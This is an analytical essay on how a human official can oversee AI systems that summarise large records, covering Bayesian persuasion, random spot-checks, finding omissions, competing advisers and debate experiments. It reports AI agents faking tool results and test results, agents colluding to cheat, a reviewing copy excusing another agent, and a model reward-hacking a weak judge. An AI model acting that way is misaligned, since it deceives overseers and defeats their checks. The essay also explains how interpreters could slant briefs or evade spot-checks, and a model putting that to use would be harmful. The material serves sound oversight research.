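|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The judge doesn't open a file in any row. When checking a file lowers her payoff by 0.4, she wouldn't open one even if the prosecutor said nothing, because acquitting everyone is worth 0.7 to her and checking everyone is worth 0.6. Access still cuts her errors by a third, because it makes checking worthwhile in the cases where his report would leave her most uncertain.

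Access changes nothing if the effort of checking is 0.5 or more, where 1 is the value of a right decision. A judge who is completely undecided already has a 50% chance of being right, so learning the truth is worth at most 0.5 to her. The official would need more than eight working weeks to read her 10,000 pages. An index that halved the reading time would have no effect on the brief if the remaining effort were still above 0.5. Below 0.5, the first reductions in effort help most. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 removes ten percentage points of error, while going from 0.1 to zero removes only three.

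### Why the file stays closed

The example is a simple case of what economists call persuasion with costly information acquisition. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, study a receiver who can buy more information after hearing from a sender. In their main model she can buy as much or as little as she likes, and she pays more the further the information moves her beliefs. They prove there is always an outcome in which she buys nothing. The sender could have told her whatever she would have learned by buying information, at no cost to himself, so he tells her just enough that she has no reason to buy any.

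Matysková and Montes find that when there are two possible facts and two possible decisions, as in the courtroom, easier checking never hurts the receiver as long as the sender gains from persuasion. It can hurt the receiver when there are more possible decisions. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the official can approve it mildly or strongly, oppose it mildly or strongly, or do neither. The interpreter agrees with her about when to approve and when to oppose but always wants the mild version, whereas she acts strongly once she is sure enough.

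If the official can't check the raw record, the interpreter makes her 87.5% sure, the highest certainty at which she still chooses the mild response. But if checking is fairly easy, an official who is 87.5% sure will look up the rest and then act strongly. To prevent this, the interpreter gives her less information. The formulas in the paper imply that her certainty falls to about 79% as checking gets easier, so she makes more mistakes than she would with no access to the record. When checking becomes easier still, the interpreter can no longer keep her to mild responses, and it does best by giving her all the information.

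A cheap check that is often wrong can also backfire. Matysková and Montes analyze a case in which the receiver pays a fixed fee c for a test that is right with probability p. She doesn't check if she is already at least p − c certain. With a perfect test, this threshold is 1 − c, as in the judge's case. Suppose instead that the judge's test is right 80% of the time and costs 0.1. The prosecutor then makes his "guilty" reports 70% reliable, the judge convicts without testing, and 13% of her verdicts are wrong.

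If the same test costs only 0.02, about 20% of her verdicts are wrong. The prosecutor now leaves her believing that most defendants have a 22% chance of being guilty, which is just high enough to make the test worth running. The test points to guilt for a third of them, and nearly half of those are innocent. Her own unreliable test produces convictions that the prosecutor could not have got by himself. An official who has a second AI run a quick check on every brief may be in this position, since models asked to check claims against a paper often accepted overstated ones. In a related model, Kolotilin (2011) also found that a better-informed receiver may be easier for a sender to influence.

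### Knowing the rule and trusting the file

The judge's low error rates depend on her knowing the prosecutor's reporting rule and on his keeping to it. *Bayesian Persuasion* assumes that he can't distort or hide a result once he has it. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same under a less demanding arrangement, in which the sender publicly chooses what he will find out, then reveals as much of it as he likes in statements the receiver can verify. For the official, this would mean a public list of the tests the AI systems ran and a way to verify any result in the brief. If the brief left out one of the listed tests, she would have reason to suspect bad news.

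*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender who follows his announced rule only with some probability and otherwise sends whatever message suits him. Suppose the prosecutor announces a perfectly accurate rule but follows it only 90% of the time, and calls everyone guilty the rest of the time. A "guilty" report is then right 81% of the time. With a checking cost of 0.1, the judge needs the report to be right 90% of the time to convict without checking, so she would open the file before every conviction. The prosecutor would have to follow the rule about 95% of the time for her to convict without opening it. An overseer who is slightly unsure whether an interpreter will follow its rule therefore can't rely on the threat of checking alone and has to read some of the record.

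The judge also learns the truth whenever she opens a file, but an overseer may not, because an AI can fake the record itself. OpenAI agents, for example, faked the results of their own tool calls.

A human prosecutor can work out what the judge would do with a weak report even if he has never sent one. An AI interpreter might do the same by reasoning about its overseer. But if its habits come mainly from training that rewards approved briefs, the threat of a check will shape those habits only if some briefs fail checks during training. In that case, developers would have to carry out real checks during training even if overseers later made very few.

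### How many checks it takes

The simplest check is to pick some of a summary's claims at random and compare each with the record. If 5% of an interpreter's claims are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is 0.95ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% when n reaches 59, so 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the error rate. The official needs 299 checks if 1% of the claims are wrong, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are wrong. If she makes 59 checks and finds no errors, she has good evidence that fewer than 5% of the claims are wrong.

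These figures apply to a large pool of claims, such as everything an interpreter has written this year. If a two-page brief contains 20 claims and one is wrong, the error rate is again 5%, but she would have to check 19 claims to have a 95% chance of finding the error. She can therefore learn much more from random checks about an interpreter's general reliability than about the brief on her desk.

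Random samples are even less useful for finding one decisive item in the raw record. Someone who read a random 700 of the 70,000 messages on the agents' board would have a 1% chance of seeing any particular one, and would have to read 66,500 to have a 95% chance. The official is in a better position if all forty pages about the backup show the failure, because any one of them is enough. Reading about 720 random pages would give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would take her 24 hours instead of 333, assuming she recognised the failure when she saw it.

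Random checks can also discourage slanted claims, but only if the interpreter faces a penalty beyond having the claim corrected. Suppose an interpreter gains 10 points from a slanted claim that goes unnoticed, and the official checks one claim in 20. If she only corrects the errors she finds, the interpreter gains from slanting 95% of the time and loses nothing the rest of the time. For slanting to lose points on average, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 190 points. A human adviser could lose his job, while an AI could be penalized in training or have all its recent briefs sent to human reviewers after one serious misstatement.

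### Finding what a summary leaves out

None of these checks would show the official what a brief leaves out. Neither of the invented briefs about the backup system mentions the battery's low-charge warning, so she would have no sentence about it to check.

To find an omission, the official has to start from the log and decide whether the brief should have mentioned what she finds there. This takes more judgement than checking a claim. A brief that shortens 10,000 pages to two has to leave out nearly everything, so she can't call a missing entry a mistake until she has decided that the entry was important. A reader without an engineer's training may be able to confirm that page 5,000 contains the words quoted in the brief, but may not be able to tell that page 5,001 matters more.

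A list of planned tests, written before testing began, would make some omissions easy to spot. If the plan included eight tests at peak load, and the brief says only that the backup took over in 60 of 62 tests overall, she can ask what happened in those eight. She doesn't need engineering knowledge or the logs to ask this. But the list covers only planned tests, so it wouldn't help her notice that the brief left out an unexpected event, such as a low-charge warning.

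She could also estimate how many faults have been missed by having two readers search the log separately. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's faults, which suggests he finds about half of all faults, so the total would be about 30. Together the readers found 25, so they missed about five. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both readers tend to miss the same faults, as two similar AI models may.

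### The best use of a single check

Suppose the official has time to verify only one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, work out which rule she should follow. In their model, a speaker knows two facts about his case and wants the listener to accept it whatever the facts are. The listener, who wants to be wrong as rarely as possible, hears his claims, verifies at most one of the facts, and decides whether to accept the case. One of their examples is an employer who has time to interview only one of a job applicant's two former bosses.

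A plan for the power grid might have one score for normal load and another for peak load, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The official wants to approve the plan only if the scores add up to at least 100. If she ignores the interpreter, looks up the normal-load score and approves when it is at least 50, she is wrong a quarter of the time.

She does no better if she asks the interpreter for both scores and tosses a coin to decide which one to verify. Half of all plans deserve refusal. For each of these, the interpreter can report one score truthfully and exaggerate the other, and half the time she checks the true one. She is again wrong in a quarter of cases.

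She does better by letting the interpreter choose which score to show her. If she announces that she will approve any plan for which it can show her one score of at least 67, she is wrong in only a sixth of cases. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. The threshold has to be this high because the interpreter will show her the better of the two scores. If she asked for only 50, too many bad plans would pass on one score, and she would again be wrong a quarter of the time.

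This works because a high score is good news whatever the other score is. In another of their examples, a suspect's lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. She can't tell from one testimony whether the other matches it, so the lawyer has no strong fact to show. She should make him state both testimonies, then pick a witness at random to question. If the testimonies match, he must have misstated at least one, and she has an even chance of catching him. With three equally likely versions of each testimony, she is wrong in 17% of cases, compared with 22% under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

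The two methods can also be combined. Suppose a plan has three tests, each as likely to pass as to fail, and deserves approval if it passes at least two. The best rule is for the interpreter to name two tests that the plan passed and for the official to check one of them at random. The official is then wrong in about 19% of cases, while no rule without random choice has an error rate below 25%. Much the same method is at work when an interpreter gives a page reference for each claim and the official looks one up at random.

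The official also has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the claim, as Glazer and Rubinstein show for the two-fact model. By contrast, she would have wanted to back down from her threat to refuse any plan without its backup test. If she announces no rule, the choice of evidence is harder to interpret. *Selected Facts* finds that a sender who picks which fact to reveal will not always reveal his strongest one, so the receiver must allow that he may be understating his case.

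Glazer and Rubinstein's listener cannot punish a lie. If she could, random checks would become more attractive, because the speaker would risk punishment by misstating a fact that she might verify.

### Whether people open the sources

Many AI summaries link to their sources, so researchers can observe whether readers follow the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 12,600 of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

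Differences between the searches may explain some of this gap, since questions and long queries were more likely to produce a summary. The searches were also everyday ones, and someone looking up an actor's age, for example, has little reason to check the summary.

But people don't check much more when accuracy is their task. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. They also rarely checked the systems whose references were less accurate, and were mostly satisfied with the answers. The study is very small, and the researchers call it preliminary. Students could also have judged some answers from what they already knew, such as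 why leaves change colour, without opening any references.

A larger experiment suggests that citations can reassure readers without informing them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions.

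Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations for just under 10% of answers (193 of 1,976), and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the web address. Those who checked trusted the answers less. This could mean that checking revealed problems, or that people checked the answers they already doubted.

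Access to the raw record can restrain whoever writes the summary even when readers rarely check it. In the example, the judge never opens a file, but the prosecutor's reports are accurate because the judge would open it if they weren't. This restraint depends on readers checking more when a summary gets worse. The students apparently did not, and the participants who trusted answers with random citations gave credit for evidence they had not looked at. If overseers behave like this, an interpreter could gain their trust by adding page references that don't support its claims.

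These readers had much less at stake than the official, and some people do check when it matters, as the developer did when he read every line of his serious software. An employer could test whether its overseers check by planting an occasional wrong page reference in a brief.

### Who should pick what to check

The overseer or the interpreter can choose what to check, or the choice can be random, and each method tends to find different faults.

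| Who picks | What the check is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Errors that occur often, wherever they are | A single decisive error |
| The overseer | Errors on the points she considers most important | Problems she hasn't thought of |
| The interpreter | Plans with no strong evidence in their favour | Serious faults in plans that also have real strengths |

If an overseer always checks the same things, an interpreter could learn to be accurate about those and careless or misleading about the rest. Random checks avoid this, but the overseer then spends as much time on minor claims as on decisive ones. Suppose a brief makes 40 claims, five of them decisive, and the overseer has time to check ten. If one claim is false and she picks all ten at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it, whether or not it is decisive. If she instead checks the five decisive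 claims and five of the others at random, she is certain to find the false claim if it is decisive and has a 14% chance if it is minor.

The interpreter can make each of these checks faster by supplying page references for its evidence. It should not draw up the list of decisive claims, because it could leave out the weakest ones to win approval. The official can draw up the list herself if she knows enough about backup systems, or ask an engineer to write one list for all plans of the same kind.

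She would also have to save some time to read parts of the log that the brief doesn't cite. If she can make ten checks, she might use seven on claims and three on random pages. Reading three pages out of 10,000 gives her about a 1% chance of seeing any of the forty pages on the backup. To find them reliably, she needs someone, such as a second AI assigned to argue against the first, to search the whole log for reasons to refuse the plan.

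## Using interpreters with opposed interests

A second AI, arguing against the first brief, would search the log for what the brief left out and show those entries to the official. The AI that wrote the brief could respond with entries of its own. The official would read only the few entries the two disagreed about, and each AI would expect the other to expose any important omission.

In the invented example of the backup-test log, the rival would answer the approving brief by citing the two failures at peak load. The approving interpreter would point to the repair and the two successful tests after it, and the rival would reply that the cause of the failures was never confirmed. After reading three entries, the official would know the main weakness of each brief. The rival would probably also mention the battery warning, which both original briefs omitted, because the rival gains from any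 fact that counts against the plan.

### When rivalry can replace expertise

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between informed parties gives a decision-maker all the information she needs, if she can verify what they tell her. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can assume that whatever a party withholds is unfavorable to it. If she is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for prior knowledge and strategic skill.

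Suppose one interpreter always wants approval and the other always wants refusal. If the official is about to approve a dangerous plan, the interpreter that wants refusal can change her mind by showing her the missing facts. If she is about to refuse a safe plan, the interpreter that wants approval can change her mind the same way. Either way, she makes the decision she would have made with all the facts, without having to know what to ask.

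This can fail if she has a third option, such as a limited trial. Suppose one interpreter wants full approval and the other wants a trial, but both prefer either to a refusal. If the log contains a fault serious enough to justify refusing, neither gains by showing it to her. Disagreement between the interpreters therefore protects her only if, whatever the right decision is, one of them prefers it to the mistake she is about to make.

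The argument also assumes that she can understand whatever an interpreter discloses. A rival interpreter would not help her much if it could prove its point only by having her read all 10,000 pages.

### Two sellers and a busy buyer

*Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) adds the effort of absorbing information to a model of competing persuaders. In its leading example, a doctor has to prescribe one of two drugs, each sold by a different company. Each drug is good (worth 1) with probability μ and otherwise bad (worth 0). The companies decide how much research to reveal, and the doctor decides how much of it to absorb. The effort of moving her belief about a drug from μ to x reduces her payoff by k(x − μ)².

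A single company that has to win over a sceptical doctor would reveal less than she would like. With two companies, full disclosure by both can be an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its policy alone. Jain and Whitmeyer prove that such an equilibrium exists if and only if k is greater than 1/2 and μ is between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k).

When k = 1 and μ = 1/2, the doctor's best plan is to study one drug until she thinks it has either a 75% or a 25% chance of being good, with each result equally likely. She prescribes it in the first case and the other drug in the second, so she picks a good drug 62.5% of the time. This uses 0.0625 in attention and leaves her with 0.5625, compared with 0.5 for choosing blindly. If the company she visits holds something back, she can learn just as much from its competitor. The company's chance of being chosen doesn't change, so it gains nothing by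 withholding.

When k is 1/2 or less, full disclosure by both companies is never an equilibrium. Companies may therefore disclose more to a busier doctor, although she uses only part of what they disclose. A doctor who could study both drugs without effort would find a good one 75% of the time.

The model also always has an equilibrium in which neither company reveals anything. The doctor doesn't look because she expects to learn nothing, so she wouldn't notice if a company revealed more. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee disclosure, even when k and μ are in the right range.

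Each company in the model discloses facts only about its own drug, and the two drugs' qualities are unrelated. So the model fits an official choosing between two suppliers' backup systems better than an official listening to two interpreters of the same log.

### Debate as a way to read one page

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a contest between interpreters of the same evidence. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

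A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit, and the same method works for the official's log. Suppose forty pages record a failure, but an interpreter claims that only two do. It must then state how many of the two are in the first 5,000 pages and how many are in the rest. Because the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the rival identifies that half. The interpreter divides it in the same way, and the process repeats. After at most 14 divisions, they disagree about a single page, which the official reads to settle the dispute.

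The paper also states the advantage in terms of complexity theory. Let H be a quick check the judge can run on a question q. With one adviser, she accepts a claim if some proof x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). With a rival adviser, some argument x must pass whatever reply y the rival gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). By checking one adviser's proofs, she can settle the problems in the class NP. With enough rounds and perfect debaters, she could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because real debaters are not perfect.

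Their experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its lit pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole picture each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels until each had revealed three. The judge favoured the true digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels in total instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

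The liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it didn't have to, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. An overseer should therefore make each interpreter commit to a specific account before the argument starts.

The judge saw raw data, but fewer than 1% of the 784 pixels in each picture. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not change them, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the revealed evidence cannot be faked. If an agent had forged its test results, as some of OpenAI's agents did, even a perfect debate could lead the official to false evidence.

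Many of the judge's remaining mistakes were like taking a 5 for an 8. The debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one could not show the dark gap that rules out an 8. A rival interpreter would have similar trouble proving from the log that nobody ran a certain test. The official can avoid this by requiring the interpreter who argues for approval to show her the page of the log that records the test.

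### Judges who could not read the text

In later experiments, judges answered questions about a long text they could not read, while debaters who could read it quoted from it. Researchers usually compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for one answer and was assigned the wrong one half the time.

Early results were mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates did not significantly improve accuracy in 2022, and that a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues found debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results from AI debaters when the text was hidden from the judge. That year, another team led by Kenton tested weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found little or no benefit when the judge already had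 all the information.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when judges could see the passage, so debate may have helped partly by finding evidence rather than by improving judgement. This is hardly an objection for the official. She is allowed to read all 10,000 pages but won't, so a method that finds the right page gives her much of what she needs.

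The comparison with a single adviser is more open to criticism, because few advisers are wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites work questioning its use as a benchmark, and reports that judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. The official can learn little from the comparison about a generally honest interpreter, but it is a reasonable test of one that would argue for approval whatever the log contained.

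### Recent results with people

Two recent experiments measured people's beliefs before and after they heard the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in statements of at most 100 words.

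| Experiment | Advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate did better in both studies. In the COVID-19 experiment, the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when a single adviser argued against those views. Carro and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. That group was still wrong about 42% of the time after the debate, so a debate of this kind would be a poor basis on its own for approving a power-grid plan.

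People who were very confident after a debate were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled two of their experiments and found that judgements made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold. An official could rely on debate when it leaves her very confident and send the other cases to an engineer.

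### When the judge is an AI

The official might also let an AI do the judging, but the evidence that this works is weaker. Carro and colleagues tested several AI judges without giving them any prior opinion. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model.

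Elasky and colleagues found a possible reason why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their experiments, a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

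Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's objections as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

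Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. They did not reject many more correct ones. This is reassuring because an interpreter whose job is to object could easily talk an official out of good plans. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement. If this also holds for human overseers, the official could get most of the benefit from a brief and one independent critique.

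Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used debate to train a model to solve maths problems. A weaker AI judge rewarded solutions it considered correct. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

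The critic could write at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. This is close to flooding, but by the interpreter meant to protect the judge. The limit stopped it, but Kenton and colleagues say it also keeps critics from explaining complicated objections properly.

### Rivals that make the same mistakes

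Two interpreters with opposed interests can still overlook the same fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means one model's errors don't help predict another's and 1 means they match perfectly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

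Buying the interpreters from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models had to pick the better of two answers. Errors correlated at an average of 0.42 between models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so the problem may get worse.

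If two interpreters overlook a fault with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both overlook it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two interpreters each overlook 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both will overlook 1% of faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both will overlook 4.8%. Replacing one of them with a weaker model that overlooks 20% of faults, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the other's, reduces this to 2.8%. The official may therefore be better off with a less capable second interpreter if it is different enough from the first.

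Shared errors are rarer on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Closer inspection ruled out two of the six. In each of the other four, the models had made the same mistake, such as giving an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Interpreters with opposed interests would not have corrected each other if they shared the same mistake.

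Supporters of debate can reply that the rivals don't need different knowledge. Irving and colleagues proposed using identical copies so that neither side would be stronger, and Kenton and colleagues' critic was the same model as the one it criticised. If the interpreter arguing for approval leaves out a fault it has found, a copy arguing for refusal has the same information and an incentive to report it. The correlations above also come from models that were all meant to give the right answer, so they may overstate the risk with models assigned to look for opposite things.

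I find this reply convincing for faults that an interpreter hides, but not for faults it doesn't recognise. If the models never learned in training that a certain error code means a dead battery, neither copy will point out the fault, even if one has an interest in getting the plan refused.

A second copy of a model also doesn't automatically act as an opponent. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that reviewed another copy's work for the Hugging Face investigators had been given no reason to argue the other side, and it made further excuses for the agent.

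### Rivals that cooperate

The interpreters might also agree, openly or tacitly, not to expose each other. Irving and colleagues reply that the game is zero-sum, so any deal that helped one debater would hurt the other. Repeating the game doesn't change this, because a debater would have to repay a favour from one round with a loss in a later one. They decided against rewarding both debaters for honesty, because the two could then tell consistent lies and both collect the reward.

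The answer holds only if winning is the debaters' sole goal. If both also aim to get the plan approved or to reduce human supervision, they can gain by cooperating. Irving and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a debater hacks the system that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. They hope its opponent would win by reporting the attempt, but say they are somewhat uneasy about relying on this.

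In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but cooperated once they had a common interest in cheating. They were not rivals, so the incident doesn't test the zero-sum argument, but it does show why an overseer shouldn't assume that two interpreters are opponents because she gave them opposite instructions. She could have someone plant a serious fault in a log from time to time and see whether the opposing interpreter reports it. If it doesn't, she won't know whether it missed the fault or concealed it, but she shouldn't rely on it in either case.

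### Claims with no short refutation

Counting failures suits debate because a false total can always be traced to a false count for some page. Other claims are harder to break down. An interpreter might argue that the backup is safe in 300 steps, each of which looks plausible. Its rival may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, so it has no brief evidence to show the official. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

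In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new form of debate called prover-estimator debate. Elasky and colleagues say it is meant to reduce the risk of arguments that persuade a judge but are hard for her to evaluate. The result is theoretical, and Elasky and colleagues did not test it in their own experiments. A simpler defence is for the official to refuse any plan whose safety case she cannot break into parts small enough to check, though she would then reject some safe plans that are hard to explain.

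A related difficulty arises when evidence has to be weighed as a whole. Irving and colleagues say that debate works well when a judge can combine considerations by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether debate works in general. For example, the two briefs about the backup differ over which failure rate is the better guide to July, and the official can't settle that by checking any page in the log. A debate can show her both rates, but she still has to choose between them.

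### Recognising the decisive page

Even a short, decisive passage is useless if the judge can't tell that it is decisive. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, whose logic she may be able to check without knowing what the terms mean. They say this will probably leave readers uneasy, and leave the question to experiments.

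Formal guarantees for debate usually avoid the problem by assuming a judge who checks correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person questioning a single model and allows for two kinds of failure. The check may let a false claim through, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. Small error rates add up in a long exchange, so an official who judges each step correctly 98% of the time would get through 14 steps without a mistake only about 75% of the time. In the page-counting debate, a calculator could check the sums and the official would have to judge only the last page, though she would still need an engineer to interpret it if it were a list of voltages.

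Using several judges may help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried with people. Voting did not significantly help AI judges. Discussion among seven AI judges raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models, but not when they were copies of the same model.

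Elasky and colleagues recommend testing before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check what the critic says. An employer could run this test by giving the official debates about last year's plans, after removing anything that identifies them. The backups in those plans have since held or failed, so the employer could compare how often she was right after a debate and after a single brief.
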